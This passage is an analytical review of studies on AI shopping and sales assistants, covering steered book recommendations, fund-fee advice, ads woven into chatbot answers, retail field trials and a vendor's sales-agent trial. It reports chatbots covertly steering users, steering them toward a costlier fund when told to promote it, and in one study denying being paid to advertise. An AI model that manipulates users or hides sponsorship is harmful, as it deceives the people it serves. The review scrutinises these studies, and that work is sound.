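The researchers randomly varied which novel the assistant favored. They instructed it to stress that novel's strengths, play down its weaknesses and avoid lying. The assistant mentioned the favored novel about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times. When one participant said they liked fantasy and crime, the assistant conceded that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, was closer to fantasy. It then asked whether they were open to other genres, and when they said yes, it presented this openness as a reason to read *Norwegian Wood*.

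Participants were 36 percentage points more likely to choose a novel when the assistant favored it than when it favored the other novel. Werner and colleagues conclude that 36% of consumers would switch if the steering were reversed. But the 36 points are the share of people who follow the assistant minus the share who do the opposite, so the conclusion is exactly right only if nobody does the opposite.

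The experiment had no neutral assistant, so the 36-point difference between its two steered groups is not comparable with the 34.4-point effect in the larger book experiment, which compared a persuading chatbot with a neutral one. The researchers argue that a neutral group's choices would fall between those of the two steered groups, which is likely, but the effect of steering in one direction depends on where they would fall. If they fell exactly halfway, that effect would be 18 points.

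Afterwards, 61% of participants said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of them named the right novel. The other 39% had not noticed, even though the researchers had told everyone beforehand that the assistant served a hypothetical seller that preferred to sell some books over others. The phrase "without detection" in the paper's title therefore fits only a minority of participants. Both versions of the assistant steered people, so the experiment did not measure how many would suspect a neutral one.

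Participants who noticed the steering still chose the favored novel more often. The effect was somewhat larger among those who did not notice, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.09). As in the larger book experiment, some people who reported no influence may have thought the pitch was good advice.

### Advice on investments with money at stake

Two similar novels leave little room for a bad choice. Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, run in April and May 2026 with GPT-5 mini, is the strongest newer test with money at stake, because one option always paid less than the other. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. Only then did they see the fees of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment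 of *x* units per period, the final value is proportional to:

(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

An investment of 100 units would become 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 with provider A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with provider B, each multiplied by the same index growth, so B is better whatever the index does. For an investment of 45 units, A is better, at 39.1 against 37.8. A is better below about 67 units and B above, a threshold few people would see at a glance.

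Without advice, 63.7% of 300 participants chose the better of two providers. Another 600 consulted a chatbot that was given their investment and both providers' fees, and was instructed to promote one of them. When the chatbot promoted the better provider, 87.2% chose correctly, compared with only 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. In a separate check with neutral instructions, the same model identified the better provider 99% of the time, so the bad advice came from the instruction to promote rather than an inability to compare the fees.

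Greubel and colleagues randomized which provider the chatbot promoted, so the 52.8-point gap between the two versions is well founded. Comparisons with the group that received no advice are slightly weaker because the researchers recruited that group on different days. Adjusting for differences between participants changed the estimates little.

The worse fund was certain to pay less, but only slightly. With 400 units to the pound and the index growing at its average rate, the expected loss from the fees was about six pence for someone who invested everything and no more than nine pence for anyone else. Participants therefore had little to gain from working through the fees themselves. Someone choosing a mortgage has far more reason to check the advice, though the calculations are also harder.

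### Advertisements inside answers

Chatbots can also promote products when people aren't using them to shop. Google began showing advertisements in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI's test advertisements appear below the answer, according to *ChatGPT AI ads versus AI recommendations*, an explainer from the industry body ADMA.

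Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested a more intrusive design, in which the chatbot worked advertisements into its answers. A language model sorted each conversation into one of 576 topics and inferred the user's demographics, interests and personality. The system then chose a relevant product from a list. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (AIhub, 2026), the researchers' account for general readers, gives the example of a diet and exercise plan that recommended a particular calorie-tracking app.

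The 179 participants, all in the United States, thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. They spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals, writing a story and drafting a cover letter. The researchers randomly assigned them to six groups of 28 to 31 people. Each group used either GPT-3.5 or the more capable GPT-4o, and saw either no advertisements, unlabeled ones or labeled ones. No group saw advertisements chosen without personal data, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of personalization.

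People who received unlabeled advertisements from GPT-4o rated the chatbot as more credible and more helpful than people who used GPT-4o without advertisements. Some of them mistook the advertisers' links for sources. Of all the groups, the one that received unlabeled advertisements from GPT-4o felt the most positive about the products they noticed, and the one that received them from GPT-3.5 felt the most negative.

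Tang and colleagues conclude that the larger model was the more effective advertiser. But GPT-4o also gave better answers in general, and its typical answer was twice as long, so a product may have benefited from the useful advice around it rather than from a better pitch. The groups were also very small. With 30 people in each of two groups, percentages near 50% must differ by about 25 points before a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Both models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about differences among current ones.

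The label was a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement. Clicking it opened a window that listed the advertised products and the user's inferred profile. About half of the people who had the link did not notice it, and only four clicked it. Even so, participants rated GPT-4o lower on every scale when its advertisements carried the label. The study did not measure purchases, so it does not show whether the label made people less likely to buy the products.

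About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to remove them. GPT-4o generally dropped the advertisements when users objected, but GPT-3.5 had trouble doing so. One person asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it denied this. Tang and colleagues recommend putting advertising controls in the conversation, since that is where people looked for them.

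With newer models, users can reduce sponsored recommendations by asking the chatbot to avoid them. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four such prompts without human shoppers. The most effective prompt reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged across ten open-source models. But users must suspect promotion before they think of making such a request.

Many participants called advertising in chatbots manipulative or intrusive, mostly after the survey had started asking about it. Their earlier ratings better reflect how users feel when they don't suspect advertising. The later answers suggest how those users might react if they found out about it, which matters to a company that depends on repeat customers.

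Advertisements were also unusually frequent, at about eight per conversation, because the system inserted one whenever the product was even remotely relevant. For example, it added a passage about making classroom materials in Canva, a design program, to a teacher's cover letter. A commercial service could advertise less often and more selectively, which would probably annoy people less and make the promotion harder to spot.

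### Finding the cheapest appliance

A shopping assistant that promotes nothing may still not help people make better purchases. In *From Clicks to Conversations*, Kaiser, Langner and colleagues built an online shop with about 300 real household appliances and an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT technology. The 70 participants, most of them students, had to choose three appliances for an elderly relative. Each had to be the cheapest model that met certain requirements. Participants were randomly assigned, with 36 using the ordinary shop and 34 using the same shop with the assistant available.

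People with the assistant took longer, chose equally well and were just as satisfied. They found the task no more mentally demanding, whereas Zac and Gal's participants found shopping with a chatbot harder than searching. One difference is that the Nuremberg participants could still use the shop's categories, filters and product pages. They often repeated steps to check the assistant's answers, and interviews showed that they were more likely to do so when those answers were slow, vague or incomplete.

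The task was well suited to an ordinary shop, because filters can find the cheapest washing machine that meets fixed requirements, leaving an adviser little to add. A shopper who does not know which features matter would gain more from a conversation. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest difference in the quality of choices, and it did not test upselling, because participants had to find the lowest price.

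The checking took time, but it kept participants from depending on the assistant alone. Shoppers would lose this safeguard in a shop that works only through chat. Kaiser and colleagues' assistant had no instruction to favor any appliance, so it remains unknown how well such checks would protect shoppers from steering. Repeating the experiment with an assistant that promotes more expensive appliances, with and without the catalog beside the chat, would test this.

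## Field experiments with a pre-sale chatbot on a retail platform

Fang and colleagues studied people who were already considering a purchase with their own money, whereas researchers paid the participants in the laboratory experiments to shop. The field study's partner company, which is unnamed, runs a large online platform where mostly small businesses sell to customers in more than 100 countries. The platform also buys and resells some products itself, and the experiment covered customers with questions about those products.

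In September and October 2023, 44,614 such customers contacted the platform before buying. It randomly assigned 29,157 of them to a language-model chatbot and 15,457 to its usual automatic message that customer service was unavailable. The platform used this message because it had few human agents and reserved them mainly for problems after a purchase. The chatbot answered questions about features, prices, stock and delivery at any hour and in many languages. Before the experiment, the two groups were similar in age, gender, years on the platform, recent logins, orders and spending.

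### More buyers and no sign of larger orders

Fang and colleagues report differences, percentages and standard errors, from which the averages and intervals in this table follow.

| Outcome | No service | Chatbot | Difference (95% interval) | Relative change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversion rate | 6.04% | 7.35% | 1.31 points (0.82 to 1.80) | +21.7% |
| Cart value | $27.96 | $26.70 | −$1.26 (−$3.29 to $0.77) | −4.5% |
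| Sales per customer | $1.69 | $1.96 | $0.27 ($0.08 to $0.46) | +16.3% |

The chatbot group had about 13 more buyers per thousand customers than the control group. Those extra buyers would have added 36.6 cents per customer at the control group's average order value. The chatbot group's average order was smaller, which reduced the gain by about 9.3 cents, to the 27 cents in the last row.

The interval for the sales increase runs from about 5% to 28% in relative terms. The experiment leaves little doubt that sales rose, but the 16.3% estimate is too imprecise for a company to budget around safely. The conversion estimate is more precise relative to its size.

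For cart value, the interval runs from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 3%, so a large increase in the average order is unlikely. The chatbot could still have upsold other buyers if small orders from marginal buyers pulled the average down. The marginal buyers must have spent about $21 each if the other buyers spent what they would have anyway, but only about $14.50 each if the chatbot persuaded the others to spend 5% more. Both figures are plausible, given that the median order in this experiment was $18.90.

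Sales of products priced above the median for their category rose by 16.6%, and sales of cheaper products by 15.9%. If the chatbot had often moved people to more expensive versions, sales of the pricier products should have risen clearly more. The additional purchases were, if anything, more often of cheaper products, although chance could explain that difference (p = 0.41). This comparison would miss a switch from a $12 lamp to a $14 one if both were in the same half of their category, but it is still the best available evidence that the chatbot increased sales mainly by getting more people to buy.

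Across the whole chatbot group, the gain was about 380 buyers and $8,000 in revenue over two months. Fang and colleagues do not know the full cost of building and running the chatbot, so they cannot say how much of that revenue was profit.

They also estimate that the chatbot is worth up to $1.64 per consumer per year, out of a total of about $5 for four uses of language models. They calculated the $1.64 by multiplying the two-month gain by six, which assumes that a typical consumer asks a pre-sale question every two months. If only one consumer in ten did so, the gain averaged over all consumers would be about 16 cents a year. The $5 total, which Columbia Business School repeats in its summary for general readers, is therefore probably too high as an average for all the platform's users.

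### How the automatic message could inflate the effect

A customer in the control group might have asked whether a coat runs small and received a message that nobody would answer. Some customers presumably left because they still did not know which size to buy. Others may have left because the message annoyed them or made them doubt that the shop would help if the coat arrived damaged. Sales lost because of the message itself count toward the chatbot's measured benefit.

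The experiment provides no way to estimate what share of these customers would have bought if the shop had never offered a chat window. If that share were, hypothetically, 6.4%, the message would have lowered the conversion rate to 6.04% and the chatbot would have raised it to 7.35%. The chatbot's gain over a shop without chat would then be about 15%, compared with the measured 21.7%.

Fang and colleagues recognize that frustration could have inflated their result. They respond with additional comparisons, in which customers served by human agents bought about as much as those served by the chatbot. This makes it more credible that the chatbot gave useful service, but it does not show how much damage the message did, because the customers served by human agents received answers too.

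One solution would be to hide the chat button from randomly chosen visitors and compare everyone who saw it with everyone who did not. Most visitors never ask anything, so this test would need far more people to detect an effect. A smaller test could include only customers who ask a question and vary the message the control group receives, for example by promising some of them a reply within a day. If a friendlier message raised purchases, part of the 16.3% difference would be due to the original wording.

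16.3% is still the right estimate of the platform's gain from replacing its normal practice during those two months. Many small sellers cannot answer questions in foreign languages or at night, so they may be in a similar position. A shop that already answers questions promptly should expect a smaller gain.

Fang and colleagues could not tell how many control customers bought later rather than not at all, which adds to the uncertainty. They found no significant shift in spending from other parts of the platform in any of their experiments, but they could not publish the tables because of commercial sensitivity.

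### Newer and less active customers

Fang and colleagues split customers at the median on three measures of experience with the platform. The relative sales gain was larger among less experienced customers for all three measures.

| Measure of experience | Sales gain, less experienced | Sales gain, more experienced | p-value for the difference | Conversion gain in points, less / more experienced |
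|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spending in the previous 30 days | 27.8% | 6.8% | 0.06 | 1.30 / 1.28 |
| Years since registration | 25.8% | 10.4% | 0.17 | 1.31 / 1.31 |
| Login days in the previous 30 days | 18.5% | 15.0% | 0.75 | 1.35 / 1.28 |

None of the sales differences meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though the one for past spending comes close. The main evidence for the paper's general conclusion that inexperienced consumers benefit more comes from its much larger tests of search and product descriptions, where several differences were clear.

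The last column shows that the chatbot added about 13 buyers per thousand in every group. Columbia Business School writes that conversion rose by 26% among newer customers and about 20% among longer-standing ones. These relative gains differ because about 5.1% of newer customers bought without the chatbot, compared with 7.0% of longer-standing customers.

Fang and colleagues suggest that inexperienced shoppers depend more on customer service because they know less about the products and have fewer other ways to learn about them. That may be true of the platform's customers in general, but everyone in this experiment had already asked a question, so the experienced customers may have needed just as much help with that particular purchase. The equal conversion gains fit this second explanation well.

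### Whether answers or persuasion produced the sales

Fang and colleagues cautiously suggest that the chatbot helped customers by informing them. More people bought, the average order did not grow, and neither returns nor ratings got significantly worse. But they had no transcripts to test this explanation, and the chatbot could have produced the same results by pressuring hesitant customers.

The chatbot raised the conversion rate by 30.3% for products that sold in low volumes, compared with 10.3% for popular ones (p = 0.02). This may be because slow sellers usually have fewer reviews, so customers have more to learn from asking. However, the difference was the only significant one among nine comparisons between types of product, and it could be due to chance.

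Two other experiments on the same platform are more informative. The first included 1.8 million customers who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, and tested a language model that interpreted and rewrote search queries. Sales rose by 2.9%, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero. Customers saw different products but no sales text from the model, so better matching is the most likely reason. The second included 4.8 million customers who visited pages for products that either kept their existing descriptions or gained model-written ones. Sales were 2.1% higher with the model-written descriptions. Among English-language customers, the gain was 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words and almost zero for the rest. A new description can supply information the page lacked, but lively text may also attract buyers simply because the page had none before.

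The search experiment shows that a language model can raise sales on this platform without persuading anyone. But the chatbot's percentage gain was more than five times as large, and persuasion may explain some of the difference. A direct test would give one group of shoppers a chatbot that only states facts from the catalog, and another group a chatbot that states the same facts more enthusiastically.

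### The platform's role and the age of the chatbot

The platform ran the experiments and supplied the data. Zhang worked for the platform during the project, and Fang and Yuan consulted for it. Donati and Sarvary declare no conflicts of interest. Managers chose which uses of language models to test partly by how promising they looked, so the seven experiments are not a representative sample of what such models do for a retailer. The researchers did publish an unfavorable result, in which model-written titles for Google advertisements drew fewer clicks and sales fell by a statistically insignificant 4.5%.

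The chatbot dates from less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Current models are more reliable and can look up stock or fill a cart during the conversation, which could increase the gain. But customers can now ask a general assistant on their phone the same question, so a shop that doesn't answer may lose fewer sales than in 2023. Novelty may also have contributed to the effect in the early months. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would persist, and it doesn't show whether these customers later returned to the platform.

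### Assistants in livestream shopping

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an older field experiment that is the closest comparison. It studied livestream selling, in which a host presents products on live video while viewers type questions. Because a popular host cannot answer thousands of viewers individually, the platform added an assistant that followed viewers' comments, detected common questions and offered help by waving from an icon on the screen. Viewers who tapped the icon could chat with the assistant privately by text or voice. Its answers came from product pages, sellers' return policies and current discounts.

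The livestream experiment ran for five days in February 2021, before today's language models. About half of the 132,199 consumers analyzed could see the assistant, and they placed 3.0% more orders than the others, with an interval from about 0 to 6%. That average includes people who could see the assistant but didn't use it, whereas everyone in Fang and colleagues' experiment had asked for help. The control group could also still ask the host questions. Both differences would make the livestream gain smaller than Fang and colleagues' gain, even if the two assistants were equally helpful.

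Spending rose by 11%, with an interval from roughly 3 to 19%. Taken at face value, the estimates for orders and spending imply that spending per order rose by about 8%, whereas cart value was unchanged in the pre-sale experiment. This is weak evidence of upselling, because the intervals overlap so much that orders and spending could both have risen by 5%. The largest spender also spent about a thousand times the average, so a few expensive purchases may have strongly influenced the result.

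The assistant's effects were clearest for new products, which had no earlier sales, reviews or ratings. This makes the larger conversion gain for slow-selling products in Fang and colleagues' experiment a little more believable. In both cases, customers seem to have responded most when they had little other information.

Wang and colleagues tried to confirm this explanation with 150 people who watched a video of a livestream and imagined shopping there. Those whose video included the assistant felt better informed and less uncertain, but also more interrupted. They rated their intention to buy at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the control group. Stated intentions are much weaker evidence than the field results.

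*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a newer test on Taobao Live, Alibaba's livestream shopping service. The test compared two versions of the system behind the service's digital presenters among 1,976,770 visitors. The new version increased views of product pages, but the report gives no confidence interval or p-value for the increase. Page views are also a poor substitute for sales. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the assistant increased orders without a detectable change in product clicks.

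### A sales agent that learns from earlier conversations

As more shops have chatbots, companies increasingly need to know how much a better one would add. In *SPAR*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace. Their agent contacts business customers, called merchants, and tries to close a sale over several conversations.

The agent keeps notes on each merchant, including what was said, why the merchant hesitated and what to try next. It also has a shared playbook of up to 50 sales strategies. After an interaction, a language model judges whether the strategy or some outside circumstance caused the outcome. The system leaves outside causes out of its calculation and gives each strategy a confidence score:

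confidence = (1 + successes) / (2 + counted attempts)

An untried strategy starts with a score of 0.5. One that has worked in six of eight counted attempts scores 7/10, or 0.7. The system promotes strategies with high scores and retires those that repeatedly fail. It can also revise strategies or add new ones. None of these changes requires retraining the language model. The model's judgment about what caused an outcome can be wrong, because it is based on a single conversation, which doesn't show how the merchant would have responded to another approach.

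The live test compared the purchases of separate groups of more than 30,000 merchants each, so it does not depend on those judgments. A purchase counted if the merchant completed it within seven days of the last conversation. The full system's conversion rate was 15.8% higher than that of the same language model with only an item description and no memory. The gain was 10.1% without the notes on individual merchants and 9.6% with a playbook that never changed.

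Those differences between versions are less certain than the overall gain. The precision of these relative changes depends on how many merchants bought. If 5% of merchants in the basic group bought, comparing two groups of 30,000 would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points around the 15.8%. If only 1% bought, the margin would be about 16 points, enough to cast doubt on the overall gain too. In either case, the test could not reliably show that the full system beat the version with a frozen playbook.

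ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, obtained a gain of similar size when it replaced an older sales system. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16.5% higher conversion in proactive selling on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Both gains are close to the 16.3% sales gain from the pre-sale chatbot, but Fang and colleagues compared that chatbot with no service, while these tests compared one automated seller with another. To decide whether to contact merchants with an agent at all, a company would need a comparison group that no agent contacted, which the test on 1688 did not have.

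## A vendor's trial of a trained sales agent on 100 websites

The agent on 1688 improved by revising its notes and strategies while its language model stayed the same. A company can also train the model itself on sales conversations, as AISO Boost did to build Javo, the agent in Tannenbaum's trial. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of AISO Boost and the study's only author. On 100 live websites, he randomized 14.8 million visitors from May 1 to September 30, 2026. Tannenbaum reports that Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with an agent built on a general-purpose model, but it is hard to see how both figures can be right.

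### Training on commercial conversations

The company started with an open model, which anyone can download and modify, and fine-tuned it on 4.6 million de-identified commercial conversations. It then trained the model on pairs of seller replies, one that had led to progress toward a sale and one that had not, to make replies of the first kind more likely. The training also included examples of following a shop's rules.

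Tannenbaum used SalesLLM, a benchmark from *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), to measure the effect of each step. In SalesLLM, a second language model plays the customer. The score runs from 0 to 10 and gives equal weight to the simulated customer's willingness to buy at the end and how well the seller advanced the sale. A separate test, τ-bench, measures how often an agent completes customer-service tasks for a retailer.

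| Model | SalesLLM score | Retail tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained base model | 5.73 | 65% |
| After the first training stage | 6.51 | 70% |
| Javo | 7.01 | 73% |
| Javo without the examples about rules | 7.13 | 58% |
| Best general model | 6.21 | 73% |

Leaving out the examples about rules made the agent slightly better at selling to simulated customers and much worse at retail tasks. Su and colleagues observed a related problem in other models, which sometimes offered unauthorized discounts.

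These tests are the clearest evidence that the training improved the model's selling, because the base model stayed the same. The field trial had no group that used the untrained base model, and Javo and its competitor differed in both underlying model and training, so the trial does not show how much the sales conversations contributed.

Tannenbaum's other publications suggest what those conversations may have been. *Answer-Reconstruction Search Density* (Tannenbaum, 2026) analyzes 808 conversations with language models from a company collection, and *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) uses 1,749. These were research samples, so the full archive could be far larger. Aiso, his search-optimization business, advertises access to millions of real conversations with ChatGPT and similar assistants. If the training data came from that archive, the "seller" was often an AI assistant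 answering a question, and the transcripts would rarely show whether the person bought anything.

### Two agents with the same tools

Eighty-five of the 100 sites sold goods or travel. The other 15 collected inquiries about services, so they had no revenue to measure. The trial assigned 5.6 million visitors to Javo, 5.7 million to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.6 million to no agent. Another 0.9 million visitors, at sites with staffed chat, could write to a human.

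Both AI agents had the same chat window, greeting, product data, prompt for each site and limits on what they could offer, and both told visitors that they were AI. An independent sales trainer had up to 14 hours to write additional instructions for GPT-5.2, as much time as the company had spent tuning Javo's prompt. This made it less likely that Javo would win simply because more work had gone into its instructions.

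| Comparison | Outcome | Expected change | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Javo and no agent | Revenue per visitor | +3 to +9% | +10.0% (5.1 to 14.9) |
| Javo and no agent | Conversion rate, all visitors | +2 to +7% | +8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Javo and GPT-5.2 | Conversion rate, engaged visitors | +8 to +25% | +21.6% (16.9 to 26.3) |
| Javo and GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +1 to +4% | +16.9% (11.2 to 22.6) |

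The gains in revenue and conversion over having no agent imply that cart value rose by only about 2%. This figure is approximate because the revenue result covers 85 sites and the conversion result covers all 100. The small increase is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that a chatbot raised sales mainly by getting more people to buy. Tannenbaum estimates that a new site of the same kind would gain between 2.3% and 17.7% in revenue.

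### Why engaged visitors are comparable

Engaged visitors can be compared fairly here because the two agents look identical until a visitor sends a first message. The engagement rates support this, since their difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Tannenbaum also counts only purchases made after the first message.

The comparison covers everything that happens after that message, including how fast the replies arrive. If GPT-5.2 answered more slowly or more often failed to answer, some visitors would have left for reasons unrelated to its sales technique. Tannenbaum planned to record timeouts and transfers to human staff, but his results include neither.

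### How the agents behaved in conversation

A language model coded every conversation for four sales behaviors. Its codes agreed well with those of human coders on a sample of 600 conversations.

| Behavior | Javo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asked about needs before the first recommendation | 82% | 61% |
| Tied a recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% |
| Resolved an objection that the visitor raised | 60% | 39% |
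| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% |
| Median messages per conversation | 8 | 6 |

GPT-5.2 was instructed to ask about needs, answer objections and propose a next step, so the differences suggest that training produced these habits more reliably than a prompt did. They do not show that the habits caused the additional sales, because a visitor who is about to buy may stay longer and so give the agent more opportunities to ask questions and answer objections. All four differences are 20 or 21 percentage points, as one would expect if they had a shared cause such as conversation length.

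There is little sign that Javo sold more by misleading people. Auditors who did not know which agent they were reading found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's turns and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. They found prohibited pressure tactics, such as false claims of scarcity, in 0.01% of Javo's turns and 0.05% of GPT-5.2's. Returns and complaints also stayed within the trial's limits.

### The general model's implied loss

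If revenue per visitor is 100 without an agent, it is 110 with Javo. That is 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2, which puts GPT-5.2 at 110 / 1.169, or about 94. The general model therefore appears to have reduced revenue per visitor by about 6%.

This figure is approximate, partly because Tannenbaum averaged the two comparisons across sites separately. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the rough 95% interval runs from a loss of 12% to a gain of less than 1%. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower, because both comparisons use the same Javo group. GPT-5.2 may have had no effect on revenue, but a substantial gain would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

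A 6% loss across a site would mean a much larger loss among the few visitors who wrote to the agent. If those visitors normally brought in 30% of revenue, they would have had to spend about 20% less than they would have without the agent. A poor agent could cause such a drop by confusing people or sending them away, but this one had accurate shop data and professionally written sales instructions. Fang and colleagues' much older chatbot raised sales, although its control group received a discouraging message.

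Tannenbaum randomly assigned some visitors to GPT-5.2 and others to no agent, so he could have compared the two directly, but he does not report the result. It would show whether the 6% loss is real, and would matter a lot to a shop choosing between a specialist agent and a cheaper arrangement with a general model.

### A gain too large for the visitors who chatted

The 16.9% revenue gain is also hard to reconcile with the 21.6% rise in conversion among engaged visitors. Visitors who never write to the agent see the same page in both groups, so the whole gain must come from the 8% who do. If their orders are the same size with either agent, they must account for 78% of revenue (16.9 / 21.6).

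Tannenbaum's planning assumptions imply a much smaller share. He expected 8% of visitors to chat, 8% of chat users to buy and 2.2% of all visitors to buy, so chat users would make about 29% of purchases (0.08 × 0.08 / 0.022). If their orders were worth the same on average as other visitors' orders, a 21.6% gain among engaged visitors would raise the site's revenue by about 6%. Even the lower end of the reported interval, 11.2%, is almost twice that.

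Larger orders could make up the difference, but purchases after a chat would have to be about 30% larger with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Tannenbaum planned to report average order values among engaged buyers, which would test this explanation, but he left them out of his results.

A labeling error could explain both problems. If 16.9% was the revenue gain per engaged visitor instead of per visitor, the gain across the site would be about 5%, close to what Tannenbaum expected. GPT-5.2 would also have raised revenue by about 5% over no agent, and orders after a chat would have been slightly smaller with Javo. However, he lists 11.3 million visitors for this result, which is the size of the two complete groups, not of their engaged members. He addresses neither problem in the limitations or appendices.

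### Other discrepancies in the report

The margin for the comparison with human staff also changes. In the plan, Javo counts as no worse than the staff if the data rule out a conversion rate more than 10% lower, but the abstract and results use a stricter margin of 7%. Javo passes either way, because the interval's lower end is a 5.0% shortfall. The appendix on deviations from the plan doesn't mention the change. Its title also refers to a "registered plan", although Tannenbaum says elsewhere that he claims no registration.

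The interval for conversion is surprisingly wide. With 8.2 million visitors and the assumed 2.2% conversion rate, chance alone would produce a margin of about 1 percentage point around the 8.0% gain, but the reported margin is 3.9 points. Differences between sites could explain the wider margin only if the true gain typically varied by nearly 20 points from site to site. For revenue, Tannenbaum estimates that it typically varied by 3 points. This raises doubts about whether the interval was calculated as he describes, although an interval that is too wide does not exaggerate Javo's success.

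The visitor counts are also puzzling. The table of results gives the same count, 8.2 million, for revenue on 85 sites as for conversion on all 100. GPT-5.2 also received about 100,000 more visitors than the other AI agent, although the plan gave them equal shares and chance would rarely produce a gap above 7,000. The gap may partly reflect sessions that Tannenbaum removed at two sites after a consent banner had created duplicate records. Some sites may also have used different shares, which would not bias the results if he compared the groups within each site.

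Two other oddities matter less. Two methods that weight the sites differently both give a revenue gain of 10.0% over no agent, with the same interval, which is possible but unusual. The p-value for this gain is labeled as adjusted for testing three hypotheses, but it matches the unadjusted value calculated from the interval. The adjustment would roughly double the p-value, which would still be very small.

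### The choice of GPT-5.2

Tannenbaum chose the general model that had the highest English SalesLLM score in a pilot among those available on April 24. A fixed rule prevents a company from picking a weak model for comparison, but this score depends on a simulated customer. When Su and colleagues tested 15 models in English with two different simulated customers, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.24. The model that sells best to a simulated customer may therefore do less well with real ones.

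GPT-5.2 was also the least persuasive of the five models in the sponsored-book experiment, although the differences between models were not significant after correction. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 in March, according to Fortune (2026), and by August Tannenbaum was using GPT-5.5 to judge answers in *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026). He acknowledges that a later model could close the gap. The 21.6% difference comes from testing one general model with one set of instructions, so a company choosing an agent today would need a new comparison.

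One of the success criteria that Tannenbaum describes as set in advance relies on *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a test with simulated smartphone buyers who resist the seller. That paper first appeared on October 9, nine days after the trial ended. Tannenbaum may have seen the benchmark earlier, but no outside record shows when he wrote the criterion. The criterion concerns only the simulated tests, so the timing does not directly affect the sales results.

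### How much weight the trial can bear

Tannenbaum discloses his position in the company and does not claim any outside statistical review or ethics approval. Many of the sites came through his network of clients and agencies, and he deliberately included many whose customers ask questions before buying. Sites with such customers probably gain more from an agent than a shop selling batteries or printer paper would.

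Tannenbaum has released a register of the sites and the code for rerunning the model comparison. The register lists each site's traffic and conversion rate before the trial, but no results from the trial. Readers therefore cannot recalculate the revenue gains or find out where the discrepancies arose.

The comparison with no agent is the most reliable because it randomized millions of visitors, counted those who never chatted, and does not depend on GPT-5.2's performance. Javo probably raised sales on these sites, but the 10.0% figure is the vendor's own estimate and shouldn't be used to forecast results for other shops. The engaged-visitor comparison is well designed and suggests that the choice of model affects sales even when everything else about the chat is the same. The 16.9% revenue gain over GPT-5.2 is too hard to reconcile with the other results to use as evidence. An independent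 analyst could resolve most of these doubts with the number of visitors, orders and total revenue for each group at each site.

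## What shop traffic and transaction records can show

Most published figures on AI and shopping come from ordinary business records, which cover billions of visits and real purchases. These records can show how many people reach a shop through a chatbot, how much those people spend, and how both change over time. Because shoppers decided for themselves whether to consult a chatbot, the records cannot show what the same people would have bought without it.

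### Referrals from ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025

In August 2024, ChatGPT began including links to shops in its answers. Shops could not pay for these links at the time. In *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, Kaiser and Schulze (2026) tracked visitors who clicked these links to 973 websites over the next 12 months. They obtained the sites' Google Analytics data from Grips Intelligence, a market research company that employs Kaiser. The sites took in $20.6 billion from 165 million purchases, about 50,000 of them by visitors from ChatGPT.

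The main analysis covers February to early August 2025. Over that period, 1.07% of visits from ChatGPT ended in a purchase, compared with 1.54% of all visits. Revenue was $1.47 per ChatGPT visit and $1.91 per visit overall. These conversion rates count visits instead of people, so someone who orders a sofa on their third visit counts as three visits and one purchase.

Such totals mix differences between sources of traffic with differences between shops. Suppose that 6% of visits to a grocery site and 1% of visits to a furniture site end in a purchase, whatever the source. If 80% of ChatGPT's visitors go to the furniture site while visitors from other sources split evenly between the two, ChatGPT's overall conversion rate is 2.0% and the others' is 3.5%, although the source makes no difference at either site. Kaiser and Schulze avoid this problem by adjusting for website, type of device and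 month. The table compares their adjusted results for other sources with ChatGPT's.

| Source of the visit | Likelihood of purchase | Revenue per visit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Affiliates (sites paid for referrals) | 86% higher | $3.57 higher |
| Paid search | 45% higher | $1.95 higher |
| Direct visits | 33% higher | $3.07 higher |
| Email | 32% higher | $2.69 higher |
| Ordinary links from other sites | 24% higher | $1.61 higher |
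| Unpaid search | 13% higher | $1.01 higher |
| Paid social media | 53% lower | $0.72 lower |

The conversion gap between ChatGPT and unpaid search is the least certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 26%, and the gap was not statistically significant in six of 12 alternative analyses. ChatGPT more consistently had a higher conversion rate than paid social media and a lower one than the remaining sources.

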